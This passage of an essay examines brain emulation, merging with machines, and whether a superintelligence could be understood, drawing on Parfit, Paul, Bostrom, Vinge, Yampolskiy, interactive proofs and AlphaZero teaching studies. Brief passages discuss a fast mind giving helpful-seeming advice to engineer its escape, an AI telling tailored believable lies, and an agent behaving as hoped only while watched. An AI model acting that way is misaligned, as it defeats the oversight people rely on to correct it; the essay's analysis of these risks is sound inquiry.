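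The largest complete map so far, published in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. According to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, it contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, and the imaging took seven electron microscopes a year. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail was about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

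Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. The cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total down to $86 billion. The images would still fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes.

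Recording neural activity is further behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals. Researchers would have to infer what most human neurons do from their structure, which they cannot yet do reliably even in small animals.

Simulations have grown faster than maps, because a computer can run neurons that nobody has mapped. In March 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems connected a model of a real fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. Models of this type treat a neuron as a leaky container for electric charge:

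τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI

Here V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value, I is the input current, R is the resistance, and τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The model has no rule for changing the connections with experience, so the emulated fly cannot form a memory. A person emulated this way could never learn anything that happened after the scan.

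Larger simulations are less faithful to any particular brain. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a model with about 10 million neurons, which one of its builders called "only the first step" in an Allen Institute account. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the JUPITER supercomputer could hold 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cortex. The networks in its scaling runs had up to about 230 million neurons, connected at random.

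*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats reading out the state of one particular brain as a separate problem from working out how brains function. Someone who hopes to survive as an emulation needs the readout, because their memories are in the details of their own connections. Bigger computers do not supply those details, and a randomly connected network would not reproduce anyone's brain, however large it was. Stanford's plan for a digital twin of the human brain relies on training a model with five years of new data, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a model might predict brain activity very well without being an emulation of any particular person.

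### A mind that outgrows its origin

Suppose engineers solve all this and the person survives the transfer. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity still could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. To live longer, it would have to grow, and he asked, once it had grown enough and looked back, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

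Parfit called two stages of a life strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct mental links as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. Two stages are continuous if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them. Suppose a growing mind loses 1 per cent of its remaining original links each month. After n months, 0.99ⁿ of the original links are left, which is about half after 69 months and 0.2 per cent after 50 years. Each month is strongly connected to the next, so the first and last stages are continuous, even though they share almost no direct links.

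Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives gradual enhancement if each stage is continuous with the one before. Parfit thought direct psychological connections mattered more than continuity, and by that standard little of the original person remains at the end.

Vinge expected the larger mind to keep everything the original had and add far more, so perhaps no links would be lost. The problem would then be that the original makes up only a small part of the larger mind, much as the biological share of a merged mind shrinks. The later mind could remember its human life perfectly and still find it about as important as most adults find one afternoon from when they were four. Better memory would not change this, because the importance of that life would depend on what the later mind cared about.

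If selves can merge, as Vinge expected, the line between one person and another may blur. He suggested that the bandwidth of a connection might help distinguish self from others. By that measure, people and their chatbots are clearly separate today.

### Choosing before one can know

Even someone who is certain to survive has to decide whether the new life is worth having. The usual method is to multiply the value u of each possible outcome by its probability p and add up the results:

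expected value = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + ...

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices nobody can assign values to the outcomes beforehand. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire, when no human knows what being one is like. Vampires all recommend it, but becoming one changed what they enjoy, so their advice may be of little use to a human. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. With merging, this answer depends on whether the person survives, since only someone who survives can make the discovery.

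People can judge some experiences without having them. Nobody needs to try chronic pain before refusing it, and an implant that prevented dementia would be easy to value. Paul's argument applies most strongly to large changes to thought and desire, which are what advocates of merging look forward to.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar claims that people can already see what is wrong with such changes. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he accepts modest enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, far beyond the human range, because much of what people value depends on being human. A three-hour marathon is an achievement because it is difficult for human legs. Someone whose mind ran a thousand times faster might find it hard to stay close to an unenhanced husband or sister.

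Agar also treats uploading as a bet. Let a continued biological life be worth B, a successful upload U and a failed one nothing. If the chance of success is p, uploading is the better bet only if pU > B. If U is twice B, p has to be above 50 per cent, but if U is a thousand times B, p only has to be above 0.1 per cent. Agar thinks U is not that much larger than B, partly because medicine may offer long biological lives anyway. So whether to take the bet depends on how much a posthuman life would be worth to the person choosing, which is the value that Paul says is missing.

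In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman could be worth a great deal. He defines a posthuman as someone whose healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what people can reach today without new technology. People already value health, understanding and love, he argues, so they have reason to want more of them than a human body allows. With the philosopher Toby Ord, he has also proposed a test for people who oppose enhancement. If they think raising human intelligence would be bad, they should say whether lowering it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best one.

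Agar has an answer to this, since his values are tied to what humans are now. But human abilities have changed before, and someone with a far shorter life and no writing could have defended that condition the same way. Bostrom's comparison with growing up is also a good reply to Paul. A six-year-old cannot judge adult work or romance, yet it would be a great pity to stay six. The comparison is weakest on evidence, because the first posthumans would have nobody to ask, whereas children are surrounded by adults who have made the change and care about them.

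### Whether small steps solve the problem

Bostrom imagines improvements that arrive one after another, with time to enjoy each. This suggests a way around Paul's problem. If every step is small and reversible, a person can try a slightly better memory, compare it with the old one and go back if they dislike it, instead of making one blind choice.

A sensible person would probably proceed this way, and it may work well for the first few steps. But going back would not restore the old situation. The person would either forget the enhanced period, and so lose part of their life, or remember having understood things that they no longer could. They would also have to decide whether to go back after the step had already changed them. If it had made them care less about their family and more about mathematics, they would decide by those priorities and might see nothing to undo.

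Small changes can also add up to one that the original person would have refused. Suppose that people will always accept a 1 per cent shift from their current values, but that the original person would never agree to more than 20 per cent in total. The twenty-first step crosses that limit, but the person taking it sees only another 1 per cent. If Dave survives his hundred steps, it is because being the same person carries over from each stage to the next, whereas approval does not.

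Ageing resembles a long series of enhancements in some ways. Many people of 20 would be appalled by who they will be at 60, but few conclude that ageing requires their consent. However, a 20-year-old has met people of 60 and can learn from others how human lives vary, while no one has yet described the range of people that a long series of enhancements could produce.

One remedy is to set limits before starting. Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise to refuse if he later asks. Someone who planned to merge could likewise give an unenhanced friend a veto. The nobleman, however, knows what middle-aged landowners are like. A person who has never been enhanced has the authority to set limits,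 but might use it to forbid a change that they would have loved had they been able to understand it. Deciding after the merger would solve that problem, but by then the person may no longer share the values that the limits were meant to protect.

The limits could cover only things the original person can already judge, such as whether the enhanced person still keeps promises and looks after their children. That would catch some of the worst outcomes. But checking would take time, and anyone who paused to do it would be competing with people who had not.

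## What it means for a mind to be beyond comprehension

Paul's argument was about the value of a life that nobody has yet lived. Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable is broader, and people who call a superintelligence incomprehensible may mean any of four things:

1. People cannot predict what it will do.
2. People cannot follow its reasoning in the time they have.
3. People cannot form some of the concepts it thinks with, however long they try.
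4. People cannot grasp what it is aiming at.

Someone can hold one of these claims without the others. An airline passenger cannot follow the pilot's reasoning but knows where the plane is going, and a small child can predict when a parent will leave for work without having the concept of a salary. Vinge compared people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people, a comparison Robin Hanson quotes in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), a collection of replies to Vinge's essay. The comparison implies all four claims, since a goldfish would fail at everything on the list.

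### Predicting what it will do

Vinge first met the problem while writing fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, reprints his account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can spend a month devising a plan that the character thinks of in a second, but cannot write a plan better than any the author could devise.

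The same reasoning applies to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out, anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns this into a general proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can make such predictions.

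This proves less than it seems to, because it applies only to someone who predicts everything without help. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and an engineer with an exact copy of a program can predict its next move by running the copy, even if the engineer can't play as well as the program. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance. He claims only that they cannot predict specific actions precisely and consistently, even if they know the system's final goals.

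In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a brilliant chess player if one cannot guess his moves. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky's best guess at the next move would be the same whichever of them was playing, because he would look for the best move he could find himself. Yet he would expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend may not know which way the car will turn at each junction, but can be confident about where it will end up.

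Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The Elo formula gives the higher-rated player's expected score, E, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for a 400-point lead and 1/1.01, or about 0.99, for an 800-point lead. The formula uses only the gap between the ratings and contains no information about moves.

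The uncertainty about the result can also be measured. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and −E log₂ E − (1 − E) log₂(1 − E) bits for a game without draws.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Uncertainty about the winner, ignoring draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

Suppose a spectator has no idea which of 30 legal moves a player will choose. The spectator's uncertainty about that move is log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits. If a stronger player takes over, the spectator can be more confident about the result but is no better able to predict the moves.

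This unpredictability is different from randomness. Arbital describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that a human observer would give to Deep Blue's next move. The observer's forecast for any single move is therefore the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move that the observer thought unlikely probably has some merit the observer missed if Deep Blue makes it, but is probably a blunder if RandomBlue does.

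It also doesn't take a superior mind to produce predictable results by unpredictable steps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. We can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will turn on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

People can therefore foresee some things about a mind better than their own, but these may not be the things they most want to know. "Kasparov wins" covers an enormous number of final positions, and nobody minds which one occurs, but outside chess people do care about such differences. Yampolskiy notes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks most of them are unsafe. A confident forecast that an AI will cure a disease does not rule out a cure with terrible side effects. The Elo formula also relies on a long record of games under fixed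 rules, and nobody has such a record for a superintelligence acting in the world.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that sounds like a proof that software is unknowable. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it ever prints the word "yes". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

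The proof starts from a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Suppose a tester could determine, for every program, whether it would eventually stop or run for ever. A programmer could then write a program that applies the tester to itself, loops for ever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops". The tester is wrong about this program either way, so no such tester can exist.

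Suppose someone had a method for telling whether any given program ever prints "yes". To find out whether a program P stops, they could write a new program that runs P with its printing switched off and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P stops, so they could use the method as the tester that Turing ruled out. The method therefore cannot exist. The same argument works for any other property that the theorem covers.

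The theorem rules out a single method that works for any program whatever. It does not show that any particular program is beyond analysis, let alone a particular AI. Anyone can see what a one-line program that prints "yes" will do. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which of the roughly 17 trillion Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols ever stop when they start on a blank tape, although no general method can do this for machines of every size.

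The theorem also holds regardless of intelligence. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and print the first example. This program is not intelligent, yet nobody could be certain that it would never print anything until Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it. A superintelligence could not decide such questions for all programs either.

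In practice, people can also ask narrower questions, such as whether a program will print "yes" within its first hour, which is easy to answer in principle by running a copy for an hour. Some programs are what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can learn what they will do faster than by running them. But Yampolskiy cites a study by Israeli and Goldenfeld in which some irreducible systems became predictable when the researchers ignored small details and described only the large-scale behaviour. Weather forecasters likewise make predictions without tracking every molecule.

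Rice's theorem gives engineers a reason not to build a system first and hope that some general test will certify it afterwards. A program designed from the start with a proof in mind may be quite easy to verify. Developers don't make large neural networks this way, but no theorem shows that every capable system has to be like them.

### Following its reasoning in time

A mind could be hard to follow just because it is fast. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that works much like a human one but faster. In his example, a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would have years of subjective time to devise helpful-looking advice that led to an escape.

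Suppose such a mind wrote down its thoughts, and a person could read them as fast as an ordinary human thinks. One minute of its thinking would take a million minutes to read, or nearly two years. Someone who read day and night for 100 years would get through about 53 minutes. The reader would understand every step, but the mind would have gone on to other thoughts long before the reader finished its first hour.

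A million readers could each take one minute's worth of reading, but they would then have to explain their parts to one another. Hanson points out that groups of people already understand things that no single member does, and manage systems too complex for any one person. Research and large companies work this way. However, sharing understanding takes time, and the fast mind would continue working in the meantime.

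Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. In his example, a lender uses a neural network that weighs 100 facts about each applicant. A short explanation for refusing a loan could cite the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. An explanation that included all 100 facts and every weight would just be a copy of the network.

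Yampolskiy supports this with a counting argument about compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no scheme can give every string its own shorter description. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by 10 or more digits. He reasons that if an explanation is a shortened version of everything that went into a decision, some decisions have no explanation.

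But most strings in this argument are random, unlike the reasoning behind a good decision. A short program can produce a billion digits of π, even though they look random. An explanation also does not have to preserve every detail. If it did, nobody would ever have explained a bridge collapse, since every atom in the bridge contributed to it. The rejected applicant may want to know whether earning £5,000 more would have changed the outcome, and a short, perfectly accurate answer to that may exist even though the network has millions of weights.

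Yampolskiy adds that people cannot explain themselves either, for example when they recognise a face, and that in split-brain experiments patients invented reasons for things they had already done. This shows that the problem is real but survivable, because people live and work with other minds that they can explain only roughly.

His argument is stronger when the full explanation is needed. He suggests that a chess program might justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. To prove that, the program has to cover every legal reply to each of its first 11 moves. If the opponent has only 3 legal replies each time, because most of the program's moves are checks, there are 3¹¹ lines of play, or about 177,000. A person who looked at one line a second would need 49 hours. With 30 replies each time, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ lines, which would take about 560 million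 years. The idea of a forced mate and each individual line are simple, but the whole proof is too long for anyone to survey unless somebody finds a pattern that covers many lines at once.

### Checking what one cannot follow

People can sometimes know that an answer is right without following the reasoning behind it. In 2020, researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time to find the two prime factors of a 250-digit number. Each factor has 125 digits, so multiplying them by hand takes 125 × 125, or 15,625, single-digit multiplications and a lot of addition. A patient teenager could confirm the result within a week or so without knowing how the researchers found it.

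Such cases are convenient because the answer comes with its own test. Computer scientists have extended the idea to claims that have no short proof, using interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover whom the checker does not trust. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

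If only one of the 1.8 × 10¹⁶ lines refuted a false claim of checkmate, a checker who tried lines at random would almost certainly miss it. Interactive proofs avoid this problem by translating the claim into statements about polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. A prover who starts from a false claim therefore has to supply a wrong polynomial that disagrees with the right one almost everywhere, so almost any question exposes the mistake. If the degree is 100 and the checker picks one of a billion points at random, the chance that the two polynomials agree there is at most one in ten million.

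The method worked for a wider range of claims than its inventors expected. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that a fast checker can verify any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take the computer an astronomically long time. This includes claims about who wins from a given position in many board games, on boards of any size, as long as the number of moves has a reasonable limit. Here "fast" and "reasonable" mean that the time, memory or number of moves grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

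Interactive proofs are a serious reply to the view that a much more intelligent mind would leave people helpless. Even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot fool the checker except by extraordinary luck. Yampolskiy worries that an advanced AI could fit its explanations to a listener's weaknesses and tell highly believable lies. This skill would not help it in an interactive proof, because the checker relies on random numbers and arithmetic rather than on how convincing the prover sounds.

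But the checker learns that the claim is true without learning why. The colour-blind man still doesn't know what red looks like. Computer scientists have designed interactive proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The claim must also be precise. "White can force checkmate" is precise enough, but "this drug policy will make people better off" is not, because nobody can write down in symbols everything it depends on. And the prover has to cooperate by doing the enormous amount of work that some of these proofs require. So interactive proofs let people trust some of a superior mind's conclusions, mostly in mathematics and computing, but don't help them understand that mind.

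### Concepts out of reach

All this assumes that people understand the claim they are checking. Vinge thought a superior mind would differ from a human one in more than speed, and he called such a difference "strong superhumanity". He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, though he allowed that the answer might be different if someone had cleverly rewired the dog's brain first. Another contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* observed that if engineers can model a small insect today, a million times more memory and speed will only give them a lot of very fast insects.

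The philosopher Colin McGinn has argued that people cannot understand some truths. In 1989 he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn sees no reason why this series should end with a species that can understand everything.

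McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know about consciousness by introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons. They know about the brain by observation, which reveals only objects and events in space. McGinn argues that concepts built from either source will never capture the property that links the brain to consciousness. He thinks this property may be natural, and even simple for another kind of mind, but that human minds cannot grasp it. He suspects that free will and the self are also beyond human understanding.

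People's failure so far to explain consciousness is only weak evidence that they never will. Physicists have also arrived at concepts that resemble nothing anyone sees or feels, such as the quantum state, by asking what would explain their measurements. McGinn replies that explaining measurements of the brain will never require consciousness. He may be right about consciousness, but his argument depends on the peculiar gap between experience and observation. It gives no general reason to think that people could not understand a superintelligence's ideas about engineering or economics.

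The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that anything is beyond human understanding. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that anyone can. The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees's speculation that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, much as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that if the brain lacks only speed and memory, computers can make up the shortfall, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no amount of computing could remove the limit, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and believing in such a realm is like believing in the supernatural.

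The first half of this rests on Turing's discovery of universality. A universal machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a rule book, a pencil and unlimited paper is such a machine, and so is the chip in a washing machine with enough added memory.

Universality does overcome some barriers that look like differences in kind. Yampolskiy cites one from formal language theory, where simple machines cannot recognise some patterns that more complex machines can. For example, a device with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory cannot check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match, because it loses count once they are nested deeply enough. The device is, in a rigorous sense, closed to the idea of a balanced formula. But with unlimited paper and suitable rules for using it, the device becomes a Turing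 machine and the barrier disappears. Deutsch can say that human limits can be removed in the same way.

Universality does not give a person insight within a lifetime. Someone who did one step of arithmetic a second, without sleep, would do about 3 billion steps in 100 years. A laptop processor does that many in roughly a second. If an AI needs a trillion steps to produce each word, a person would take over 30,000 years to work out one word by hand, and even then would have no idea why it was the right one. The washing machine's chip could also produce the word, and nobody thinks the chip would understand anything by doing so.

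One reader of the forum post argued that a severe enough memory limit restricts which theories a person can entertain, which in effect makes it a limit in kind. Another suggested that they could teach their kindergarten self the rules of Boolean logic, but that the child would have no idea what the rules were for and could not reconstruct them after forgetting them. A third correctly pointed out that Deutsch distinguishes running a computation from explaining something. The case for universal explainers therefore has to rest on something other than Turing's result.

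In Patel's *David Deutsch*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch distinguishes the brain's hardware from the software of ideas that runs on it. Patel asked whether the 21 to 24 per cent of Americans who score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could explain quantum computing, when they cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that they could if they acquired the necessary ideas and wanted to, because a group that large cannot all have defective brains. He compared them to a friend who will never learn Mandarin because he does not want to enough.

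No failure to understand a subject could count against this answer, because Deutsch can always attribute it to a lack of interest or preparation. He also guesses that an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone changed its neurons intricately enough, as in Vinge's example of the rewired dog. If rewiring is allowed, apes can understand quantum theory too, and "people can understand anything" no longer distinguishes people from apes.

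The second half of Deutsch's argument is even weaker. McGinn's hidden property does have an explanation, just not one that people can grasp. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would answer that people are universal and chimpanzees are not, but that is the point in dispute. As one forum reader remarked, nobody can list the ideas that humans are unable to have. People could at most notice that something keeps confusing them.

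Hanson makes a more modest case, which I think is the best on this side of the argument. He questions whether minds form a hierarchy in which those at each level can't understand those at the level above.

On his account, goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all. Theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and restricted ones. Humans moved from restricted to general when they acquired language. If there is no similar threshold above that one, the comparison with goldfish fails, and a superintelligence could explain a new concept of mind to people, or they might work it out themselves.

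An unsigned piece in the same collection describes a mind born finding today's most advanced theorems as obvious as people find counting. It would start far ahead of humans and explore faster, but a broad-minded human might still be able to understand everything it found "given time and data".

Nobody has shown that humans could understand every concept given unlimited time, so some concepts may be permanently beyond human comprehension. This possibility may matter less than it seems, because a concept that would take 10,000 years to learn is already out of reach for someone who lives for 80. Turing's proof doesn't remove this limit, since it assumes unlimited time.

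### Grasping what it wants

Yudkowsky could predict that the drive would end at the airport only because he knew where his friend meant to go. If a passenger does not know the destination, the outcome is harder to predict with a better driver, because that driver can reach more places. So if we did not know a superintelligence's aims, we would lose most of the reassurance that the Elo formula offers.

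Vinge expected strange aims because he thought minds themselves would change. He argued that ideas of good and evil assume separate, fairly stable minds that exchange information slowly. If a mind split into 100 copies for an afternoon and then recombined them, it would be unclear whether a copy that sacrificed itself for the others was being generous or just removing a duplicate. Human words for motives, such as selfishness and loyalty, may not fit such a mind.

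Bostrom replied in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* that people will build the first superintelligences and so should be able to influence what they value. Being clever would give a superintelligence no reason to abandon its most basic values. It might devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, although it is hard to see why anyone would build it to do so. One could therefore forecast the far future by listing the values its builders are likely to hold and asking what the world would look like if each prevailed.

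The park benches example shows that an aim can be alien and still easy to understand. Bostrom's argument is weakest in assuming that the builders will succeed in giving the machine the values they intend, though he allowed that they might make a serious mistake. Today's developers shape an AI's behaviour by training it, and cannot simply look up what it has come to value.

People can try to infer a superintelligence's aims from what it does. Arbital suggests that if the results of an agent's past actions have a short description, that description may well be its goal. Even without knowing the goal, people who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it was moving electricity efficiently for some purpose. Inferring aims from behavior works less well when an agent knows people are watching, since it could produce the results they hope to see until it no longer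 had to.

Even if we knew what posthumans were aiming for, much would remain unknown. Bostrom gives the example of a universe arranged to contain as much pleasure as possible. Nobody can now say what physical structure that would require or what the pleasure would feel like. He accepted that posthumans might be as inscrutable in this respect as Vinge feared, but denied that this would stop ordinary humans from making useful predictions about them.

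### Kurzweil's reply

The arguments above mostly support Kurzweil's claim that abstraction lets people say something now about the future he forecasts. People can foresee some results without knowing the steps, verify some conclusions without following the reasoning, and understand an aim they would never share. This is enough to reject the claim that life after the Singularity is completely incomprehensible, but it falls well short of supporting his detailed picture of it.

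Kurzweil also claims that merging will itself improve people's ability to understand. He agrees in *The Six Epochs* that unenhanced humans will eventually think too slowly to keep up. But in the introduction to *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he writes that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

As a forecast, this argument need not assume the merger it is meant to defend. If Kurzweil has independent grounds for expecting people to merge with machines, he can fairly add that merged people will understand more. But those grounds are the four premises about computing power, biology, competition and rivalry, and they are shaky. If AI advances and the merger comes late or never, people will face a mind beyond their comprehension with only their present abilities.

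The reply is circular as a reason to merge. Someone who hesitates because they cannot understand what they would become learns only that they will understand it afterward. A cult could make the same promise, perhaps truthfully, about its highest level of membership.

If the link between brain and machine is slow, or if the brain can take in only tens of bits per second, most of the comprehension will happen in the machine part. That comprehension is the person's own only if the machine part is the person, which Kurzweil already has to claim in his account of survival. Deutsch's argument that people are universal explainers has the same difficulty. He told Patel that people could match any faster mind by using the same technology to speed up their own thinking, so in the hardest cases his argument for human understanding also relies on enhancement.

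One reader who discussed Deutsch's argument online accepted all of this. They thought that with slow enough improvements to their brain, their future self could come to understand anything, but could not come back and explain it in terms their present self would understand. An enhanced friend who recommended the change would have a similar difficulty. The listener could check any claims that came with a test, but would have to take the rest on trust, as they would with claims from a machine.

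## How far people have understood superhuman systems so far

Programs play chess and Go better than the best people, and in 2026 AI systems settled mathematical questions that experts had failed to answer for decades. Researchers can therefore test how well people understand what such systems do. Understanding can mean knowing that a result is right, grasping the method well enough to use it elsewhere, or knowing how the system works inside. Someone who watches a chess program win knows that its moves were good, but may not know why it chose them, let alone how its neural network produced them.

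### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another and that helps the learner solve a task. This definition makes understanding testable, because a student who has grasped a concept should do better on new positions.

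AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. The program also searches through possible continuations and settles on the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues compared positions from the preferred continuation (z⁺) with positions from continuations that AlphaZero rejected (z⁻), and looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for every pair. The product v · z scores how strongly a position shows the concept, so the condition means that the preferred line always has at least as much of it as the rejected ones. Many lists of weights can satisfy this. The researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero and keeps the concept simple.

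Many of the resulting candidate concepts were already known to people or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions showing it. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then tested whether they could rebuild each remaining concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, and dropped the 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts that failed. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates passed both tests.

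The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
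| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 (46 per cent). That is a large gain from a few hours of teaching without any explanation in words, but the evidence is weak. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. The researchers found that a program learned more from practising on a concept than on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may have improved partly because they got used to the kind of puzzle.

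The players' comments are more convincing than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, before retreating to that square. This seemingly wasteful detour leaves the pawn where it weakens Black's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. After seeing the line, the grandmaster could explain what the detour achieved. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, then solved two of the four new ones.

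Strong players already knew how to provoke a weakening pawn move, but AlphaZero's way of combining this with a slow, strategic queen sacrifice seems to have been new. The players knew both ideas and needed to be shown how to combine them, so this was not a case of McGinn's cognitive closure, where a kind of mind cannot form the concept at all.

The training failed to convey another concept, which involved accepting a loss of material and a less safe king in return for space and active pieces. One grandmaster solved a puzzle of this kind before the training and got one wrong afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players rely on rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that AlphaZero never learned. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

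The study shows that people can learn some concepts that a superhuman program uses and that are new to them. It cannot show that they could learn all such concepts, because the researchers tested only concepts that a weaker program had already learned. They rejected the other candidates, most of which were probably trivial, but any concept too deep to teach would have been rejected too.

### Go players after AlphaGo

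A much larger record comes from Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo startled commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have made instead, and rated the human's decision as better the closer its chance came to the program's. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 per move.

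Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

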